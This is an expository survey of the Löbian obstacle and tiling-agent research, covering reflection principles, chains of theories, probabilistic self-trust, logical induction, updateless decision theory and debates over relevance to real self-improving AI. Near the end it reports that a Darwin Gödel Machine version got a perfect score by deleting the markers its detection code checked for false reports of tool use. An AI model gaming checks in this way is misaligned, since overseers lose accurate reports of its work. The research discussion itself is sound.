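The theorem assumes that a formula of arithmetic defines the sequence of theories, since otherwise we couldn't write P(n). Each T_n must also prove from this formula which theory comes next. Both assumptions hold when a program lists the theories, which is the case if each agent writes the code of the next. The theorem does not cover sequences that arithmetic cannot define, but no program could list them.

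An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, pressing is the fallback, and the agent may wait only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. Waiting is as good as whatever the next copy achieves, so the proof needs reflection for ZFC. ZFC does not provide this, so the agent finds no proof and presses. They conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that any solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The informal argument depends only on how far an agent relies on its successors, and researchers have found a version of it in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

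### Reflection for a limited class of sentences

If full reflection forces the theories to be unsound, we can ask for less of it. The chain built by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, adds only one axiom to PA at each stage:

T_n = PA + (ψ(n) → "T_(n+1) is consistent").

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC. The consistency proof is nearly the same as for Herreshoff's chain, with consistency statements in place of reflection. But now consistency is enough for soundness, because the only axiom of T_n outside PA is the true statement that T_(n+1) is consistent.

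Because T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, it also proves reflection for T_(n+1) for all Π₁ sentences. If T_(n+1) proved a false Π₁ sentence φ, then ¬φ would be a true Σ₁ sentence, so PA would prove it, and T_(n+1) would prove both φ and ¬φ. "ZFC is inconsistent" is a Σ₁ sentence, so T_n cannot infer it from T_(n+1) in the way that ruined Herreshoff's chain.

An agent can therefore keep approving successors indefinitely as long as its goal is Π₁. In a computable world, "for every t, no disaster happens by time t" is a Π₁ goal, but "someone eventually presses the button" is not.

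Π₁ goals cover more than avoiding disaster. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that compares a suggested action a with a fallback d by their discounted rewards. Let u(a,t) be the expected reward at time t after choosing a, always between 0 and 1, and let γ_t be the weight of time t, where the weights have a finite sum. The total for a is at least the total for d exactly when, for all N and M,

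Σ_(t≤N) γ_t·u(a,t) + Σ_(t>N) γ_t ≥ Σ_(t≤M) γ_t·u(d,t).

The left side gives a the best possible rewards after time N, and the right side gives d no reward after time M. If a computer can calculate the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights exactly, it can check each case, so the whole statement is Π₁. Discounting works here because the distant future makes little difference, whereas the agent with the button doesn't mind any delay.

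Each successor in this chain is strictly weaker than its parent, because T_n proves everything T_(n+1) proves and also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. Fallenstein notes that the ordinals measuring the theories' strength can fall only finitely often, and conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA. The successors lose no provably total functions, because each T_n is PA plus one true Π₁ sentence, and adding such a sentence to PA adds no provably total functions. None of these theories proves Goodstein's theorem, but the same construction works over a stronger base, such as ZFC, if ψ(n) refers to a suitably stronger theory.

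Łełyk and Walsh's paper shows how much further such a chain can go. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₙ sentence. This is equivalent to all its Σₙ theorems being true, and to all its Πₙ₊₁ theorems being true. An agent that can prove its successor's theory 1-consistent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs of Π₂ sentences, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

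| What each theory proves about the next | Theorems of the next theory it can rely on | Is there a computable infinite chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Π₁ | Yes, with sound theories |
| It is 1-consistent | Π₂ | Yes, with sound theories |
| It is 2-consistent | Π₃ | Not if the theories are themselves 2-consistent |
| Every uniform reflection axiom | All | Only with unsound theories |

So Fallenstein's chain is not the best possible. In a chain for 1-consistency, T_n's axiom is conditional on a stronger theory having no proof up to n of a false Σ₁ sentence. Checking this condition requires finding an example for each Σ₁ sentence proved, and the time needed eventually outgrows every function the stronger theory proves total. But the agents can have some goals that require something to happen. If each agent has a time limit on its search for proofs, "someone eventually presses the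 button" is a Σ₁ sentence, and a 1-consistent theory proves it only if it is true. Some agent in the chain must then reach its time limit without finding a proof that justifies waiting, and it presses the button.

The button argument also explains why the table changes at 2-consistency. When proof searches have no time limit, ∃k>n P(k) is a Σ₂ sentence, and T_n needs reflection only for sentences of that form. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved the impossibility by a different method that resembles the index shift. Dropping the first theory of a chain leaves another chain, and the first theory's 2-consistency lets us prove that the assumption "there is such a chain" is consistent. This proof uses only that assumption and basic arithmetic, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules the assumption out.

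Łełyk and Walsh find that whether a non-computable chain can exist depends on how a formula describes the sequence. A Π₁ formula that picks out each theory's axioms directly can define a chain for 2-consistency. But even a Σ₂ formula cannot define one if it instead gives a program that lists each theory's axioms, at least when every theory proves that the next one has such a program. An agent has to give its successor a program, so the first kind of chain seems of little use to it.

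### An unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, lets the parent and the successor use exactly the same theory. We add a constant κ to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, but no axiom specifies which one. The theory T_κ is PA, with induction for formulas containing κ, plus the axioms

κ > 0 → ∀x(□_T(κ)⌜φ(x,κ)⌝ → φ(x,κ−1)), one for each formula φ.

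If T_κ proves a statement about κ, it can conclude the same statement about κ−1. The box means provability in T_κ itself, which would normally lead to a contradiction, but reducing κ to κ−1 prevents this.

We can show by induction that all theorems of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because they apply only when κ > 0. Now suppose that all theorems are true when κ is k, and let κ be k+1. Each new axiom then states that if T_κ proves φ(x,κ), then φ(x,k) is true, which follows from our assumption. So all the axioms are true when κ is k+1, and therefore so are all the theorems.

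Consider a parent acting at time 0 and a successor acting at time 1. Let S(t,k) mean that no disaster happens during the k steps starting at time t. The parent wants to prove S(0,κ), and the successor takes an action b only if T_κ proves Do(b) → S(1,κ). The parent reasons as follows:

1. If κ = 0, S(0,κ) covers no steps and is trivially true.
2. If κ > 0 and the successor takes action b, then T_κ proves Do(b) → S(1,κ).
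3. By the new axiom, Do(b) → S(1,κ−1). The next κ−1 steps are safe.
4. Building the successor causes no disaster during the first step, so S(0,κ) holds.

The successor must guarantee κ steps from time 1, one more than the parent needs. It can approve its own successor by the same argument, in the same theory. Someone who knows that T_κ is sound for every κ can conclude that the line of agents is safe forever.

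The agents themselves can't conclude this. Each one proves only that the next κ steps are safe, and it has to treat κ as an unknown finite number. If we specify the number by adding κ = 5 as an axiom, with the box now referring to the enlarged theory, then κ = 5 is a theorem and the new axioms yield κ−1 = 5, a contradiction. We can't even add κ > 0, because T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". An agent must allow for the possibility that κ is 0 and its successor's theory is inconsistent. It approves the successor anyway, because its goal does not extend beyond step κ. This seems an odd attitude for an agent that we want to care about the long run, although the agent takes the right actions in practice.

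T_κ also proves no theorems beyond PA's unless they mention κ, because replacing κ by 0 throughout a proof in T_κ makes the new axioms trivial. T_κ can prove "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", but it can't prove Goodstein's theorem itself. Roughly speaking, if κ is k, the agent has k rounds of reflection over PA, and from its point of view the successor has one round fewer. The parent can use a successor's proof of a purely mathematical fact only on the condition that κ > 0. Starting from ZFC would give every agent far more mathematics to work with, but any strength gained by reflection would remain conditional.

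### Model polymorphism

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) develops a related method called model polymorphism. The method needs a reflection principle, which the paper implements in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). The paper derives this principle from an assumption about large sets rather than adding it as an axiom.

The assumption concerns strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building sets from smaller ones. A collection of this size can serve as a universe of sets in which all the axioms of HOL are true. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that universe. Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that φ means the same thing inside the universe as outside it, so φ is true.

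One such cardinal justifies only one round of reflection, because the inner proof can't assume that the cardinal exists. Let LCA(t) say, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t,v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Their principle states:

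If HOL proves ∀t(LCA(t) → Safe(t,v)), then ∀t(LCA(t+1) → Safe(t,v)).

Suppose the current version, v0, installs v only after checking a proof of ∀t(LCA(t) → Safe(t,v)). Given LCA(t+1), the principle implies that v is safe for t updates. Installing v takes one update, so if v0 is safe until then, v0 is safe for t+1 updates. This proves ∀t(LCA(t) → Safe(t,v0)), which is the same condition v must meet to be installed. The extra cardinal in the assumption offsets the extra update, and v can use the same reasoning to approve its own replacement, even one with a different replacement mechanism.

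The variable t has the same role as κ, but it is an ordinary variable and the theory doesn't have to refer to itself. The name comes from the proof, which uses a slightly different model of HOL for each t. Concluding that the first version is safe for any number of updates requires LCA(t) for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory. The required proof must also cover t = 0, where no inaccessible cardinals are assumed, so ordinary HOL has to be strong enough to prove that each version behaves safely until its first replacement.

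The implementation ran into problems that weren't obvious from the theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) attributes the most important of them to HOL's polymorphism, its use of type variables to let one theorem cover many types. The large universe is itself one of these types, and it can't contain a copy of itself. A straightforward attempt to reflect a statement about the universe produced the assumption that the universe was smaller than itself. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this for the principle above, but left building a self-modifying system to later work.

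## Trust based on probability and the dispute over relevance to real AI

Every agent discussed so far accepts a successor only after finding a proof. Most reasoning about the future is less certain than proof, and an agent that reasons with probabilities might only need to be nearly sure of its successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the original obstacle, but self-reference still limits what a system can believe about its own probabilities.

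### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to describe its own probabilities almost exactly. They start with a theory T, such as ZFC, and add a symbol P to its language. P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to φ, and P⌜φ⌝ is the expression in its language that stands for this number. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning they come from some weighting of the models of T, where P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems of T therefore have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.

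Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when the system was certain that it did. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why this is impossible. Self-reference gives a sentence G that is equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1. Under the ideal rule, P(G) would be less than 1 exactly when the system was certain of G, that is, when P(G) was equal to 1. The four researchers therefore kept only one direction:

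if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

This holds for all rational numbers a and b and every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." This sentence, G, is equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ < 0.3, and therefore to G. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ > 0.3, and therefore probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) is exactly 0.3. The system assigns probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower interval around 0.3. But it assigns a probability of only 0.3 to P⌜G⌝ being below 0.3, because that is what G states.

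In the models where P⌜G⌝ is below 0.3, it is below by less than every positive rational number, which is possible only in nonstandard models. The effect is strangest when the threshold is 1, because the system assigns probability 1 to G and also to the statement that its probability for G is slightly less than 1.

The usual response to Tarski's theorem is a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth only for the ones below it. An agent that used such a hierarchy to describe its successors would again have to place each successor lower than the one before. Another response allows some sentences to be neither true nor false, but MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that this leaves many interesting sentences undefined, not just the paradoxes. The probabilistic principle covers sentences about P in the same language that contains P, and P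 assigns every sentence a probability.

A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist. Given a coherent assignment Q, a response to Q is any coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to "P⌜φ⌝ lies strictly between a and b" whenever Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. A suitable assignment is one that is a response to itself. For the 30% sentence G, if Q(G) is below 0.3, every response gives G probability 1, and if Q(G) is above 0.3, every response gives it probability 0. If Q(G) is exactly 0.3, the responses must give probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ lying in each open interval around 0.3, but this does not settle which side of 0.3 it is on. They can therefore give G any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3. If responses also had to give probability 1 to the exact values of Q, every response in this last case would give G probability 0, and no assignment would be a response to itself.

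Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does this for all sentences at once. It requires that any mixture of responses to Q is also a response to Q, and that when both Q and the responses to it converge, the limit of the responses is a response to the limit of Q. The second condition holds because the intervals are open. The theorem does not provide a way to compute the probabilities.

The system also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because a contradiction would follow. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from much weaker assumptions. It adds one rule to a minimal set of probability axioms. If a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. This is the derivability condition D3 with certainty in place of provability. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does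 not have probability 1". The system is certain that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false. If λ does have probability 1, then by the new rule the system is certain that it does, and hence certain that λ is false. A sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. But this is what λ states, so we have proved λ, and it must have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The corresponding rule for provability doesn't lead to a contradiction, because a consistent theory can't prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, whereas the probability axioms imply that a sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1.

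A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a further problem with using P to make decisions. Let G be "P⌜G⌝ < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so its expected value is 9. Option B always pays 5. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The reflection principle then puts almost no constraint on what the agent expects if it chooses A, and the agent may consistently believe that G would probably be true in that case. With that belief, it chooses B, which confirms its certainty about its choice.

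### Procrastination again

Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein showed in 2014 that almost the same button argument used for proofs also defeats this system. A simple version needs only the principle and coherence. Let agent n press the button unless P assigns at least 0.99 to the sentence Eₙ, "some agent after n presses". Suppose that P(Eₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. By the principle, P assigns probability 1 to this fact, and therefore to agent n+1 pressing, so P(Eₙ) is 1. If P(Eₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99, then so is P(Eₙ), because Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ. In both cases P(Eₙ) is at least 0.99, so no agent ever presses the button.

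This is coherent for the same reason as in the version for proofs: someone does press the button in nonstandard models.

Reflective oracles fail in the same way. A reflective oracle answers whether a randomised program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with more than a given probability. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid liar paradoxes. Let Bₙ be a program that should output 1 if agent n or any later agent presses the button. It can't run infinitely many agents, so it checks agent n and asks the oracle about Bₙ₊₁. Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability less than 1, and otherwise it may press or not. The oracle can consistently answer that every Bₙ outputs 1 even if no agent presses, because each answer depends on the next one rather than on an actual press. Discounting would probably help here,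 as it did for proof-based agents.

### Learning to trust later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that can run, although far too slowly to be practical. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them daily while a slower process searches for proofs. If the probabilities are treated as prices for bets on the statements, the defining condition is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

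Self-trust follows from this condition. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly speaking, the theorem states that

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately, for large n.

If the algorithm supposes that it will later assign φ a probability above 80%, it already assigns φ about 80% or more on that supposition. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly exploit the difference between the earlier and later prices. The exact theorem blurs the condition "above p" slightly to deal with sentences like the one about 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, although the algorithm can't prove its background theory consistent, it becomes confident that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction, where "short" can mean any computable length that grows with n.

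This is much closer to how people trust their own reasoning. However, the guarantees hold only in the limit, and Demski and colleagues point out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The self-trust theorem also concerns the later beliefs of one algorithm, but an agent choosing a successor needs to know that the successor will act well.

### Tiling with expected utility

Demski and colleagues consider actions directly. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that is willing to pay expects to gain $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to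 pay, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason to modify itself.

The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on whether self-modification produced it. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent makes one decision in advance and never has to trust a later one.

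UDT 1.0 chooses an action only for the observation at hand, so it has to reason about its other choices and can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever an entire policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

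Their third theorem gets closer to real trust. The agent knows it will use the UDT 1.0 rule to make its later choice but doesn't know what it will choose. Each self-modification may change only one later choice and can't force further modifications. Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway. The theorem still assumes coordination, meaning that the later action that looks best by itself also looks best in combination with the best current action.

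The remaining assumption is the most questionable. The agent must expect "whatever my calculation picks" to be worth at least as much as the best combination of actions it can name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Like reflection for the proof-based parent, this assumption lets the agent go from "my successor will judge this action best" to "this action will be good". They describe their current results as sketches and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support a more realistic theorem.

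### MIRI's case for the logical problem

In MIRI's 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares say that advanced AI is unlikely to run on formal proofs, but they defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They accept that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. However, they argue that it suits reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use logic whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of a new version.

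Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare this to autopilot software, for which people already use formal methods. They contrast a military drone, which existing techniques might show obeys its rules of engagement, with an artificial general running an entire war, which would have to invent strategies that nobody could list in advance.

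They also argue that similar problems affect reasoners that don't use proofs. The 2014 result about procrastination supports this better than an analogy would, because Christiano's system was a serious attempt to escape the limits of proof. However, the result still concerns an idealised agent with an infinite future and no preference for acting sooner.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents the Löbian obstacle as a way to start on a harder problem; Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect it to prevent anyone from building AI. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a proof stays valid whatever else one learns, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. The methods for proof-based agents therefore don't apply directly to probabilistic ones, and the post describes the choice of a decision rule for self-modifying probabilistic agents as an open problem. In the discussion below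 the post, a defender of the work argued that the formal model was useful even where it was wrong, because it let people say exactly what was missing.

A critic in the same discussion replied that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions based on which games it wins. The critic thought that with so many possible models and so little information, work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. The procrastination result weakens this objection somewhat because it shows the same problem appearing in several models, though it doesn't show that the problem appears in the systems people actually build.

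### Evidence instead of proof

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, had anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers. One reviewer, who shared Christiano's doubts on the question, thought that reflection was probably not an issue for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of this, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. The reviewers and MIRI also both expected that people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares disagreed with the reviewers in thinking that such systems would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research could influence which kind of system came first.

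If ordinary evidence can support self-trust, then Löb's theorem is not a general obstacle to self-improving AI, and the case for studying the theorem depends on how much confidence is needed. Human self-trust is a weak guide here, because people don't rewrite their own minds thousands of times.

A second reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics, using logic only when it helped. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. That inference seems hasty, because a heuristic with a fixed deadline, for example, can approximate the reasoning of the procrastinating agent and still press the button. The same reviewer suggested adding enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but MIRI wanted to understand why its best models of reasoning couldn't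 handle self-reference at all, and working around the problem would not explain that.

Another objection came from a graduate student who had worked on program verification. An AI chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. If it wants to replace the routine that selects its actions, it can divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and record that one group may lead to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. This simplified system includes every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. If no path through it leads to a disaster, no real sequence of events does either, and an algorithm can check all the paths.

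A participant in MIRI's workshops replied that such methods work by following in detail what a program does. Nobody can do this for the last in a line of a million AIs that each design the next, so the argument has to be abstract and runs into the Löbian obstacle. The reply is convincing for successors with that much freedom, but the student's methods could still cover a great deal of self-improvement.

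### Which systems need reflection

Current self-improving systems mostly rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the requirement of proof. A language model edits the code of a coding agent, and the system tests each new version on programming benchmarks. The score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The system needs no reflection principle because it never infers that a change is good from the existence of a proof that it is good.

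The scores may not be a good reason to trust a new version. In one experiment, Zhang's team tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for. The 2013 post had warned about roughly this kind of change, arguing that statistical tests are unsuitable when a modification could alter how a system represents its goals and cause a catastrophe.

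A system could instead require every change to come with a proof of some specific property, and check that proof with a program it never modifies. For example, it might replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one after checking a proof that the two always give the same output. The system doesn't need reflection for this either, since it only has to follow the rule. Its designers do need to believe that whatever passes the checker is true, but they can justify this in a stronger theory or simply assume it.

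The system needs reflection when it has to justify the rule for itself. This happens if it is going to replace the checker with one that accepts new kinds of proof, or build a successor that will act on proofs the parent has never seen. Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL was a step towards such a system, though an external reviewer pointed out that it apparently had no proof checker that could run inside HOL. Soares replied that MIRI wanted to encourage developers of verification tools to make those tools suitable for systems that change themselves, and did not aim to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

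By 2025, Demski and colleagues still wanted to know when an AI will preserve its own safety properties, but they considered it perhaps even more important to know when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions. They also considered the reverse case, in which an AI lets people correct it or shut it down because it trusts their choices. They acknowledged that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice on these questions.
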